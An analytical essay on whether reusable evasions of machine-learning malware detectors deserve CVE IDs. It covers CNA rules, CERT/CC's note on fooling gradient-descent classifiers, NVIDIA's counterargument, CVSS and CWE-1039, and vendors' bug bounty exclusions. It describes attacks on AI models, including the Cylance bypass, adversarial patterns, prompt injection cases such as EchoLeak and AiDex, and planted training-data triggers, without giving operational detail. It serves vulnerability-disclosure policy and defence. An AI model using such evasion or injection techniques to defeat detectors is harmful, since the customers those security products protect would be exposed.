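CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide what gets a CVE ID under the CVE Program's rules. *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) contained no strict definition of a vulnerability. A version that took effect in August 2024 included a definition and a rule on bypassing detection. That rule is unchanged in *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, from May 2025, but the CVE Program rewrote it in August 2026.

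| | 2020 | 2024 and 2025 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | No strict one | A weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability; conditions that allow a policy violation | Unchanged |
| The vendor calls an issue a vulnerability | Others must accept this | Others should agree | Unchanged |
| Someone bypasses a detector | No specific rule | Not a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails | Not a vulnerability if detection is inherently imperfect, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability |

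The current definition of a vulnerability has two halves joined only by a semicolon, and the rules do not specify whether an issue must satisfy both. An evasion fits the second half, which is CERT/CC's definition, more easily than the first. A researcher can therefore cite the second half to argue that an evasion is a vulnerability, while a vendor can cite the first to argue that it is not.

The 2024 wording's example of an exception depended on what the vendor had claimed. Zoller's archives would probably have qualified, because they contained malware that the products already recognized. A vendor's general promise to stop malware probably would not be enough for the exception to apply, because it names no specific pattern.

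The 2026 wording shifts the focus from the vendor's claims to the technique. A learned detector is inherently imperfect, because its vendor accepts some misses when setting the threshold. A researcher who reports a reusable model bypass therefore has to show that one of the two exceptions applies or argue for a third, which is possible because the CVE Program gives the two only as examples.

Neither exception is easy to apply to a model. A detector that misses 80% of altered files may still catch 99% of ordinary ones, so it is hard to call the technique "fundamentally ineffective". The other exception is partly circular, because under it, a bypass counts as a vulnerability if the implementation contains a vulnerability.

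The second exception works well for discrete defects, which received CVE IDs long before the rule existed. A July 2009 record, reproduced by CIRCL, covers modified ZIP and CAB archives that got malware past IBM's Proventia products. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-1716 (GCVE-0-2025-1716)* (2025) covers picklescan, a tool that checks AI model files for malicious code. Its list of unsafe functions was missing an entry, and all versions before 0.0.21 are recorded as affected. The excessive weight Cylance's model gave to text from one game could also count as a specific flaw, but only if a CNA accepts that what a model has learned is part of the implementation.

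The CVE Program's working group on AI seems to make a similar distinction. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, the group has looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. Its early view was that an injection that only bypasses detection should generally not get an ID, while one that exposes personal data could. The record for EchoLeak fits this view, since it covers the leaked data and leaves out the classifier.

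However, the rule on detection is only a recommendation, because these rules use "should not" to mean "not recommended" and "must not" to prohibit. In December 2025, when the earlier wording still applied, a CNA published an ID for a bypass of BullWall Ransomware Containment. According to GCVE (2025), this product raises an alarm when someone modifies a certain number of files, which the customer can set. If the setting required several files, an attacker with an account could encrypt a single large one unnoticed. The record mentions no trained model, but learned detectors also have thresholds that let some attacks through.

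Under the CVE Program's rules, a vendor's opinion carries more weight when it accepts a report than when it rejects one. Other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree with a vendor that decides its own product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for a vendor that decides it doesn't. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID so that people can discuss the issue under one name. CNAs must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the program names machine learning as an example.

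In January, the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the program, discussed a case in which a vendor had refused to accept that a reported issue was a vulnerability. Another CNA disputed this on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the CVE record itself. The minutes name neither organization, so the product may not have been a detector. Some participants said that deciding what counts as a vulnerability can be "complex and ambiguous".

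At another CVE Board meeting, participants disagreed about how to settle such disputes. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to show both sides' views in the CVE record and let its users decide how to respond.

### The argument that an evasion is a vulnerability

The argument for treating a reusable model bypass as a vulnerability has three premises:

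1. An antivirus product promises to block malware.
2. An attacker can reliably get malware past the product by making a repeatable change.
3. A condition that allows someone to break a product's security promise is a vulnerability.

If all three premises are true, the product has a vulnerability. The third restates CERT/CC's definition, and researchers can test the second by altering files and counting how many get past the detector, as Skylight did with Cylance.

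The first premise is the weakest. If a vendor promises to block all malware, every missed sample breaks that promise, and every antivirus product has more vulnerabilities than anyone could list. If the vendor promises to block most malware, one very effective trick might not break the promise, because most attackers do not use it.

A vendor's own statements sometimes help determine whether an evasion is a vulnerability. McClurg predicted that Cylance's engine would stay effective as attackers adapted, which is close to an explicit promise about altered files, and Skylight's results contradict that prediction. But few vendors make claims that strong, and a CNA would have to judge whether such a prediction amounts to a policy.

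### An error rate as the policy

Spring and colleagues suggest a more precise promise, in which the security policy might be the rates of false positives and false negatives that a vendor accepts when it ships a classifier. An attacker who can supply inputs that would otherwise be rare could then violate the policy by pushing the error rate above the accepted level. They suggested this while considering whether CERT/CC's 2020 note on fooling trained classifiers deserved a CVE ID.

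Suppose a vendor's policy accepts missing 1% of malicious files, and a trick raises the miss rate to 80% for files an attacker has altered. Whether the trick violates the policy depends on which files the 1% limit covers.

The miss rate could be an average over all the malicious files that a customer receives. If a customer receives 10,000 in a month and attackers have altered 100 of them, the detector misses 99 of the ordinary files and 80 of the altered ones, or 1.79% in total. If attackers alter only 10 of the next month's 10,000, the total is about 1.08%. A vendor that tolerated up to 1.5% would have a vulnerable product in the first month but not in the second, although the product had not changed. CERT/CC's definition avoids this result because it concerns what the conditions allow. An attacker could alter every file, so the conditions allow a miss rate of 80%.

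The vendor could instead say that the 1% covers only ordinary files, like those in its tests, in which case the trick violates no policy. This fairly describes what the vendor measured, but it makes a poor security policy. People who write malware routinely try to avoid detection, and few customers would pay for a promise that doesn't cover those attempts.

If the 1% also covers altered files, the trick clearly violates the policy. But given enough time, an attacker could find a trick that does the same to almost any detector. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner defended it. A usable policy would therefore have to specify how much effort by the attacker it covers, for instance by setting a maximum success rate of 20% of files for someone who changes at most 50 bytes. Google's researchers measured the repaired Magika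 model in roughly this way. None of the antivirus vendors in these disputes appears to have published such a limit.

The error-rate argument is also too broad unless it accounts for the attacker's effort. An attacker can test many malicious programs and send only the ones the detector misses. The miss rate is then 100%, even though the attacker has altered nothing. Taken literally, the proposal would classify every detector that ever makes a mistake as vulnerable.

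But at a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has to try 100 programs on average to find one that passes, and has to use whichever one that is. With the trick, an attacker needs 1.25 attempts on average and can usually use the program that suits the attack. The 1% rate protected customers partly because attackers needed many attempts, and the trick removes most of that protection. A reusable model bypass can therefore violate the policy, while a missed sample does not.

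Spring and colleagues warn that security analysts may find statistical policies difficult to reason about, but analysts would need very little statistics for a gap as large as the one between 1% and 80%. If only 1% of altered files passed, the chance that three independently chosen files would all pass is one in a million. Small gaps are harder to prove. A detector that misses 1% of files will miss 15 or more out of 1,000 about 8% of the time by chance, so a researcher who finds 15 misses has not shown that the true rate is 1.5%.

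Several analysts at CERT/CC preferred to classify the problem in the 2020 note as a general kind of weakness, without a CVE ID. One of their reasons was that attackers cannot control the input to every model. That reason does not apply to malware detectors, which exist to examine files that attackers have made. Another was that many organizations must promptly fix any vulnerability with a CVE ID, but the only known remedy was to add more layers of defense. This second reason is a practical objection to assigning an ID and does not show that the definition excludes the problem.

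### NVIDIA's argument against

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a broader case. The chipmaker argues that most of the CVE IDs people propose for models really concern one of three things: flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behavior that models share. It puts susceptibility to altered inputs in the last group. The argument has three steps:

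1. A model that misclassifies an altered input has not malfunctioned, because it "applies its parameters as trained".
2. All models with unrestricted access are open to such attacks, so the trait is not a flaw in any particular one.
3. A CVE ID would only restate this and would not help anyone fix the problem.

NVIDIA compares the model to a database behind a website. If the website passes an attacker's commands to the database without checking them, the database runs them as designed, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA argues that the application around a model should likewise control access and detect malicious queries, and that any CVE ID therefore belongs to the application.

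NVIDIA allows one exception. It accepts that a model may deserve an ID if someone deliberately planted examples in the training data so that a hidden trigger later changes the model's output, because such a model is a discrete object that people can track. But a model with a hidden trigger also applies its parameters as trained, so the first step of the argument is not enough to settle the question, and the argument depends on the other two.

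### NVIDIA's two questions and malware detectors

NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE ID. The first is whether the model has failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property. For a model that labels vacation photos, the answer is usually no, because nobody relies on the labels for security. A malware detector is meant to tell malicious files from harmless ones, so if it passes ransomware, it has failed its intended function and put the customer's files at risk.

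The database comparison also doesn't fit malware detectors. NVIDIA wants the application to detect malicious input before it reaches the model, but in an antivirus product the model itself does that detecting. Controlling access doesn't help much either, because an email filter has to accept messages from strangers, and anyone can buy an antivirus product and experiment with it at home.

The best reply on NVIDIA's behalf is that the vendor meant the detector to classify most files correctly without too many false alarms, not to resist every altered file. A bulletproof vest made to stop handgun rounds has not failed if a rifle round goes through it. This reply would be convincing if antivirus vendors, like vest makers, told buyers which attacks their products should withstand. Without that information, customers have little reason to assume that the protection excludes files altered to avoid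 it.

The second question is whether the issue is unique to one model, so that an ID would help users recognize and fix it. The general fact that altered files can fool learned detectors does not meet this test, but the Cylance bypass probably does, because the weakness was in one company's product and customers could look for the version that fixed it.

The attacks of Yang and colleagues, which got most of their modified files past 11 antivirus products, are a harder case. Customers would learn little from eleven new IDs unless each vendor could name a cause and a version that removes it. NVIDIA's objection is reasonable here, but it depends on the facts of each case, so it does not support a general rule against assigning IDs when a model is fooled.

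The second question is also more about whether an ID would be useful than whether a vulnerability exists. CNAs first determine whether a vulnerability exists, then decide whether to assign an ID. They should assign one whether or not a fix is available. They should also assign one when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. A customer who learns that attackers can easily get past a detector can tighten its settings or add another layer of defense, even if the vendor has no new model.

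### The workshop's doubts about what counts

The participants in the 2022 workshop, which research centers at Georgetown and Stanford organized, took a position between these two. Musser and colleagues adopt CERT/CC's definition in their report on it and speak of "AI vulnerabilities" throughout, but they list four differences from vulnerabilities in ordinary software:

- They usually arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers can hardly predict them before training or test every possible input afterward.
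- Repairing them may require costly retraining, or may not be feasible.
- They may be short-lived, or affect only some versions of a model.
- People are often deeply uncertain about what "counts" as a vulnerability in the first place.

The first three differences make a flaw harder to find, fix and track, but a definition that covers design decisions still includes it. The short life of some flaws could weaken the claim that an attacker can "reliably" defeat a product, but only if the vendor retrains often enough to stop the bypass from working.

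The fourth difference, which bears directly on the definition, is that it is hard to say where expected behavior ends and an attack begins. As an example of expected behavior, Musser and colleagues describe people who wear sunglasses to make it harder for face recognition to identify them. They add that this difficulty may not be unique to AI.

This doubt is less serious for malware detectors than for face recognition. Honest developers and criminals both compress programs with packers, so packing alone does not reveal an attack. But a detector that labels packed ransomware "harmless" is wrong, whatever the reason for the packing. When face recognition fails to identify someone wearing sunglasses, there may be no error that anyone needs to prevent.

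Spam filters are closer to the sunglasses example. A shop that rewords its newsletter to keep it out of the spam folder does much the same as an attacker with a copy of Proofpoint's scoring model. Recipients may disagree about whether the newsletter is spam, and without a reliable list of correct verdicts, a rise in the filter's error rate is hard to measure.

### Three test cases

The two arguments and the current CVE rules can be compared on three invented cases. In each, the detector normally misses 1% of malicious files.

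| Case | Argument for | NVIDIA's argument | Current CVE rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses one new file | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
| One repeatable change gets half of all samples past | Vulnerability | No ID unless the cause is specific to this product | Probably not, unless a CNA finds a specific flaw |
| The same change works, but another layer stops every file | Not a vulnerability in the whole product | No ID | Not a vulnerability, because it has no security impact |

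Both sides agree that the first case is not a vulnerability, because the attacker has no method for hiding other malware. Under the 2024 wording of the CVE rules, the answer could have been different if the vendor had explicitly claimed to detect that piece of malware.

The definitions lead to different conclusions in the second case. The bypass makes misses 50 times as common, and an attacker needs only two attempts on average. It meets CERT/CC's definition if the product's policy covers files that attackers have altered, as it must to protect anyone from a determined attacker. But the detector still catches half of the samples, so a CNA could reasonably decline to call it fundamentally ineffective. The CNA would have a better reason to assign an ID if the vendor traced the bypass to one cause, such as the game text in Cylance's case. If the same change worked on most vendors' detectors,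 it would look more like a general kind of weakness, and it would be unclear how many IDs to issue.

In the third case, the customer gets the promised protection even though the model fails, but only if the other layer stops every file before it does harm. Suppose a behavior rule stops nine out of ten files that get past a model, whether or not an attacker has altered them. A trick that raises the model's miss rate from 1% to 80% then raises the product's from 0.1% to 8%. Customers are safer than with the model alone, but the trick still makes an attacker's files 80 times as likely to get through. Protection is also incomplete if the rule stops ransomware only after it has encrypted some documents.

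Whether an evasion counts as a vulnerability can also depend on the product's settings. CNAs should generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes made by an authorized user. A vendor therefore cannot dismiss a bypass by pointing to a protection that it ships switched off, though it is not to blame if the customer switched the protection off. In the 2017 dispute between Cylance and Black Hills over a customer's network, the CNA would first have needed to establish which protections were on by default.

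## Whether an identifier belongs to the algorithm, the model or the product

If a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) accepts that a reusable model bypass is a vulnerability, it still has to decide whether the CVE record should name the algorithm that trained the model, the trained model, or the product that contains the model. It could also withhold a CVE ID and treat the problem as a general kind of weakness. The choice affects who has to act and how to tell when the problem is gone.

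### The algorithm

In 2020 Spring and colleagues used thought experiments to work out what would happen if algorithms or models received CVE IDs. Their example of a flawed algorithm came from VU#425163, a note CERT/CC published that March about fooling classifiers trained by gradient descent. This method repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's parameters to reduce its error on training examples. CERT/CC called the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm", because anyone who can interact with such a classifier can fool it with enough effort. In the cases it knew of, this took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

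The formal statement is about neural networks. The parameters with the lowest average error are usually too hard to compute, so training uses gradient descent to find parameters that are good enough. If the resulting network gives an input x the label y, then according to CERT/CC, an attacker can find another input x′, less than a distance ε from x, that the network gives a completely different label.

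CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", a claim that is more plausible if ε is a small but fixed distance. The word cannot mean that every distance works, however small, because a network's output normally changes gradually with its input, and a tiny enough change leaves almost any label as it was.

Distance is also a poor measure for malware because, as Spring and colleagues point out, an attacker who can write to a file can usually change as much of it as they like. Skylight only had to keep its altered programs working, a condition that the formal statement leaves out.

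An ID for this algorithm would cover only some antivirus products. It would cover Cylance's detector, which was a neural network, but not the decision trees that Joyce and colleagues trained, which fall outside the formal statement. CERT/CC notes that vendors tend not to disclose their algorithms, so customers often could not tell which kind they had.

### How the counting rules lead to one ID

The CVE Program has assigned IDs to algorithms before. MD5, a method for computing short fingerprints of files, has CVE-2004-2761 because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues therefore applied the 2020 CVE rules to VU#425163 step by step:

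1. An attacker who pushes a classifier's error rate above the accepted level arguably violates a security policy, so the flaw can count as a vulnerability.
2. Products that share the same faulty code share an ID. This rule does not apply, because developers can write their own code for gradient descent.
3. If developers can implement a function securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own ID. If no secure way exists, all the products share one.
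4. Nobody knows a secure way to train a network by gradient descent, so the flaw gets a single ID.

They contrast this with floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractions. Its errors are well known, but programmers also know how to handle them safely, so each program that mishandles them gets its own ID.

The case also met the remaining rules. The flaw was public, anyone could use the algorithm, and CERT/CC was authorized to assign IDs for flaws it coordinated. Spring and colleagues concluded that the note seemed to deserve a CVE ID under a literal reading of the rules.

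The third step is open to challenge. The rule's test is whether there is "no option to use the functionality" securely, which is different from whether anyone can train a network that resists every attack. A factory might use a network only to sort its own parts, where no attacker can influence the input. If that counts as secure use, each product that exposes its network to attackers should get its own ID. The rules also favored several IDs when it was unclear whether the functionality could be used securely.

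Some of their colleagues at CERT/CC objected for other reasons. They worried that models vary in how exposed they are, that no complete fix exists, and that nobody owns gradient descent. A standards body had specified MD5 and could act as its vendor. The nearest equivalent for gradient descent is the researchers who described its use for neural networks in the 1980s, and asking them for a patch makes little sense. The lack of an owner does not rule out a CVE ID, however, because abandoned software can receive one too. The group did not settle whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change, and the note has no CVE ID.

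An ID for the algorithm would also have been of little use to Cylance's customers. It would have applied to the product before and after the July 2019 patch, so they could not have used it to check whether they had the fix. According to the CVE Program, IDs let people share information with confidence that they mean the same vulnerability. An ID for gradient descent would not give them that confidence, because one person could cite it when discussing a malware detector and another when discussing a self-driving car.

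### A severity score of 10.0

Spring and colleagues then tried to rate the flaw in VU#425163 with CVSS, which asks raters to consider the "reasonable worst case".

| Part of the rating | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Attackers can cause some errors remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Attackers can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | Some systems accept inputs without a login |
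| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | A fooled model can alter the behavior of the car or robot that contains it |
| Confidentiality | None | They left this out to see whether it mattered |
| Integrity | High | The model gives the wrong answer |
| Availability | High | A car that leaves its lane could crash |

The CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality. Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was unsuited to such flaws.

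Part of the problem is that the rating combines the worst features of different attacks. The car crash comes from a demonstration in which stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes, and someone has to place those stickers in person. Rating this as a physical attack, with nothing else changed, would lower the score to 7.3. A remote attack on an app that sorts vacation photos, with a low loss of integrity and no wider effects, would score 5.3. The flaw in Proofpoint's email filter received 3.7.

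An algorithm therefore has no single severity that would help a customer decide what to fix first. CERT/CC left the individual values blank in its note, which shows a base score of 0. Readers could mistake that score for a finding that the flaw is harmless.

### The trained model

In their other thought experiment, Spring and colleagues imagined an ID for particular trained models. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. The hypothetical ID, "CVE-tee", applied to publicly available versions of both models.

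A record about one model and one attack can give more specific advice than a record about gradient descent. For example, if a printed shirt can fool a detector, someone who uses that detector to watch a building could require a uniform and have people enforce the rule. They could also switch to infrared cameras. An attacker would then have to produce a pattern of heat, which is much harder than printing a shirt.

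Finding every copy is difficult because programmers have rewritten Faster R-CNN for several software libraries, and no list shows which products contain one of the resulting models. Spring and colleagues also feared that researchers might stop sharing models if they thought an ID discredited their work.

They expected at most several hundred new IDs a year for models, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs of all kinds in 2019. But they also held that a well-informed attacker can fool any model, which would mean that every released model should have an open ID. Their estimate makes sense only if someone has to demonstrate a particular attack before a model gets an ID.

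Models that change often are harder to label. YOLOv2 had been available since 2016, but a vendor might retrain a malware detector every week. The 2020 rules set no minimum lifetime, although Spring and colleagues thought some versions might be too short-lived to deserve an ID. Suppose a vendor retrains its model weekly without trying to stop a particular bypass, and a researcher tests the same trick on each version:

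| Model | Altered files that pass |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80% |
| Week 2 | 45% |
| Week 3 | 9% |
| Week 4 | 30% |

It is unclear which of these versions the record should list as affected. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, attributes this kind of difficulty to models' lack of "distinct exploited and non-exploited states". A version of ordinary software usually either contains a bug or does not. A CNA could set a limit of 20% and list weeks 1, 2 and 4 as affected and leave out week 3, but another CNA could just as reasonably choose 5%.

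Under the 2020 rules, versions got separate IDs only if their fixes were independent, so four IDs would make little sense if one repair, such as a cap on the abused feature, would protect all four versions. A single record could list every affected version, but someone would have to keep testing new versions and updating the record. For a cloud model, most of the listed versions would be out of use by the time customers read it.

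### The product version

CVE records usually name a product and its affected versions, which suits scanning tools. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can use the version number alone to determine that CVE-2017-9788 affects it.

The same method works for a product whose model has been fooled. According to the record reproduced by GCVE, the Windows Hello flaw affects Windows 11 version 24H2 before build 10.0.26100.3775. A company can compare that number with the builds on thousands of computers without knowing anything about Microsoft's model. The build number also shows whether the company has met any deadline for fixing the flaw.

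NVIDIA favors naming the application or framework for a different reason. It blames most attacks on the software around the model. For example, when attackers copy a model by sending it queries, NVIDIA faults the application for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail. This view fits Proofpoint's filter, which revealed its scores to outsiders. It fits Face ID less well, because Apple fixed the models themselves, but users could still tell from the iOS version whether they had the fix. A CNA can therefore name the product without accepting NVIDIA's view of where the fault lies.

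Version numbers are much less helpful when the model runs only in the vendor's cloud, because customers usually cannot see the version and have nothing to install. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE IDs to flaws in software that it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. It also excludes model behavior such as jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its restrictions. If a security vendor adopted the same policy, bypasses of its cloud detector would generally get no ID, even if they affected every customer.

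The CVE Program allows IDs for hosted services, but its members were still discussing how to use them in January 2025. The CVE Board planned to propose a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", apparently records of flaws that customers don't need to act on.

A record for a cloud model could give the dates when the model was vulnerable instead of version numbers. A vulnerability scanner could not use those dates, but customers could recheck files or emails that the model had passed during that period. Products with models in both the cloud and an installed agent need both dates and version numbers. A record for the Cylance bypass, for example, could have listed the date of the cloud correction and the first fixed version of the agent.

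### Naming the weakness

The CERT/CC analysts who opposed an ID for VU#425163 preferred a CWE category. If two web browsers each write data past the end of the memory reserved for it, each flaw gets its own CVE ID, but both records can refer to the same CWE category. CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that fail to handle inputs altered to mislead them. Spring and colleagues thought either a flawed algorithm or a flawed model could be an example of it.

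For this category, GCVE advises developers to use adversarial training, combine several models, have people review uncertain cases, and make output less detailed so that attackers learn less from it. But a category does not identify an affected product or fixed version, so customers cannot scan for it or fix it to meet a deadline.

Few CVE records carry the label, and these three, which GCVE describes, have little in common:

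| CVE ID | Product | Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-20071 | Cisco products with Snort | Crafted traffic gets past FTP inspection | 5.8 |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Windows Hello | Altered input leads to a false identification | 5.1 |
| CVE-2025-3578 | AiDex before version 1.7 | Users manipulate a chatbot into listing other users' credentials | 9.3 |

Users could prompt AiDex's chatbot to perform actions that should have been unavailable to them, which is closer to prompt injection than to fooling a recognition model.

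In 2020 CWE-1039 was the only category for attacks on machine learning, but the catalog has since grown. Cisco describes a working group that reviews proposed AI categories. CIRCL reproduces an entry on prompt injection that Max Rattray of Praetorian, a security company, submitted in June 2024. The AiDex flaw would probably fit better under that entry.

A CVE record can include a CWE category, so a CNA does not have to choose between the two. The general finding in VU#425163 fits a category better than a CVE ID because it has no owner, version or complete fix. The Cylance bypass had an owner and a version, though perhaps not a complete fix. If the product had received a CVE ID with CWE-1039 attached, customers would have known what to update and researchers would have known what kind of flaw it was.

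### How many CVE records involve attacks on AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system in which some AI agents proposed classifications and others criticized them. It sorted the records into three groups: records unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the software used to build and run AI, and attacks on AI itself.

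| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in AI software | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Evasion accounts for only part of the 0.52%. Maugeri sorted those records further using the classification in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, which covers poisoned training data, privacy breaches and abuse as well as evasion. By this count, at most about 670 records concern evasion, and only some of those would involve security products.

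Even that limit is uncertain, because attacks on AI are so rare in the data that small classification errors matter. If the system had wrongly classified just 0.5% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as attacks on AI, it would have added 630 records to the group. It could also have missed attacks that a short CVE description did not explain. Maugeri recommends more detailed write-ups and the use of full advisories in future studies.

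Counts also depend on the definition of an AI vulnerability. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports 6,086 AI-related CVEs, about three times Maugeri's total. Neither count can include bypasses that never received an ID, such as the Cylance bypass, so a low number does not mean that evasions are rare. Maugeri found more disclosures of attacks on AI from 2024 onward, which could reflect more attacks, more research or a greater willingness to assign IDs.

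### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has moved toward assigning identifiers to products but has been slow to settle its guidance. In January 2025 its AI working group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get identifiers. By October the group had a draft playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. According to CVE Board minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves.

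Those minutes mention prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, but not malware detectors. Board members also wanted clearer guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses, the choice CERT/CC's analysts faced with VU#425163. No final version of the playbook appears to be public, so the August 2026 rule on imperfect detection remains the program's most direct guidance on evasions. It covers whether evasions are vulnerabilities, but not what the record should name.

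Much of the CVE Program's recent work on AI is about using AI to find flaws in software, which is a different subject. Participants in a July 2026 forum, summarized by the CVE Program (2026), said AI had sharply increased the number of reports they had to check. They also described gaps in the data that links records to products, but did not agree on broader changes to the program.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign IDs to flaws they find. Their records must identify each product by its repository or download and give the most useful available information about affected versions. A detector that exists only in a vendor's cloud fits these rules poorly because it has no download to name. The companies also must not assign an ID for a product whose vendor is a CNA, so if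 one of their models found a bypass in such a vendor's detector, the vendor would still decide first whether to assign an ID.

### Fewer records with added detail

A CVE ID has also become less useful on its own. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), previously aimed to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE record. On April 15, 2026, it announced that it would do this only for records that met its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). The others still appear in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority".

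NIST made the change because CVE submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. It added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but still could not clear its backlog. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast by the engineer Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026. At its 2025 pace, NIST could add details to about 60% of them.

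Because NIST may not complete every vulnerability record, the vendor's own record of a bypass in a learned detector matters more. If the vendor leaves out the affected versions and the record is not a priority, NIST may never add them, and scanners that rely on the NVD may miss the flaw. NIST also decided to move all backlogged records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, so some older records may stay incomplete too. Users can request missing details by email, but NIST adds them only as resources allow.

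NIST will also no longer routinely publish its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. If a vendor is a CNA and gives a bypass of its own detector a low score, the NVD is therefore less likely to publish a different one. In 2020, by contrast, the NVD began with its own assessment of the Proofpoint flaw.

Patch deadlines may also become more selective. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA recently issued a binding directive telling federal agencies which vulnerabilities to prioritize, and has urged private organizations to follow the same guidance. At the DEF CON security conference, a CISA official said security leaders should be prepared to argue for never patching some flaws. This weakens one of the CERT/CC analysts' objections to assigning IDs to flaws that have no complete fix, because fewer IDs would oblige organizations to do something impossible.

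## What bug bounty programs pay for

Most security vendors pay researchers for flaws that let an attacker take over a product or steal data from it. They are much less willing to pay when a product fails to detect something. Of ten vendors, four explicitly refuse to pay for missed malware, and none publishes a rule on flaws in a trained model. Google and Elastic have made exceptions, and their rules show how a vendor could pay for a bypass method without paying for every missed file.

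### Vendors that exclude missed malware

ESET's *Discovered a security vulnerability?* excludes "Issues that can be covered by adding a detection signature". That fits missed samples but might not cover a reusable model bypass. ESET also excludes "Local AV engine bypasses", which probably rules out most bypasses on an ordinary computer. It does not define "local", so a researcher could argue that a bypass on a mail server still qualifies. Even then, the reward would be a "goodie bag", because ESET pays cash for flaws in certain websites but not for flaws in its products.

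In *Report a vulnerability*, Kaspersky directs reports of undetected malware to a separate email address. It also excludes "Local bypass and attacks started with administrative (or higher) privileges", which could mean all local bypasses or only those that need administrator rights. Under either reading, Kaspersky lists no reward for fooling the detector, because its price list covers only running code, gaining privileges and disclosing sensitive data. It does pay for a bypass that results from taking over the product. Its largest reward, $100,000, is for an attack on the product's communication channel that runs malicious code inside the antivirus program itself. One reason it gives is that such code would bypass detection.

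SentinelOne's *Report A Security Issue* has the broadest exclusion. It rules out "Agent Detection Misses", meaning any failure of the company's agent to identify a threat, with no exception for a method that works on many files. SentinelOne also asks participants not to discuss vulnerabilities outside its private program without written consent, even after it has resolved them. A researcher who reports an evasion there may have to keep it private without being eligible for payment.

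Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls and other security products, has a narrower exclusion, covering false negatives in which no signature or feature detects "a specific instance of an attack". A reusable model bypass might still qualify, because it hides many attacks. However, the company also tells people to report any "product feature bypass (false negative)" to customer support, without limiting this to single instances, so a researcher with a general method could easily be directed to support too.

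The company has treated a general method as a vulnerability before. Vulners' *CVE-2020-1999* describes crafted network packets that got data past the signature-based detection engine in its firewalls. The record lists affected versions and a low integrity impact, much like Cisco's record for the Snort flaw. The firewall flaw did not involve a trained model, but it shows that the company did not treat every missed attack as a support request.

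### Vendors that do not mention it

Bitdefender says its program covers "virtually everything" with its brand, but its examples of qualifying flaws are leaks, crashes and ways to run code. It mentions neither models nor undetected malware. An older program page from Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for other companies, listed "Bitdefender Antimalware Engines" among the products in scope. Being in scope did not guarantee payment for getting past the engine, as Zoller learned when Bitdefender reversed its position in 2019.

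Microsoft's Defender bounty program covers only some Defender products, including a service that checks links and another that monitors cloud applications. For Defender for Endpoint, which includes antivirus protection, the program covers only the public APIs. It also excludes flaws that affect only the local machine. A malicious file that evades Defender on one computer therefore probably does not qualify, although Microsoft may still consider an excluded report under its standard award policy.

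The list of exclusions in CrowdStrike's *Report a security bug* does not mention missed detections, evasions or models either. This may be because CrowdStrike focused its program on its own websites and other public infrastructure, with a top reward of $5,000, according to an undated copy of its rules on HackerOne, another bounty platform.

Trend Micro owns the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws in many companies' products. Gorenc (2020), in *Announcing a Targeted Incentive Program for Selected Trend Micro Products*, offered special rewards for running code, gaining privileges, disclosing information and bypassing authentication in three Trend Micro products. The offer did not mention missed malware. The Zero Day Initiative's *How It Works* lists the privilege an attacker gains as one of the current criteria for setting a price. An evasion would rate poorly on that criterion,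 since passing a scan gives a file no privileges.

Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* advertises the largest regular reward of the ten, $80,000, for running code on a Windows machine without any action by the user. In 2025, Sophos received seven valid reports about its Windows product and paid $9,600 in total for them. Sophos says it rewards flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its products. An evasion's eligibility therefore depends on whether it could do this, which researchers and vendors also dispute in their disagreement over CVE IDs.

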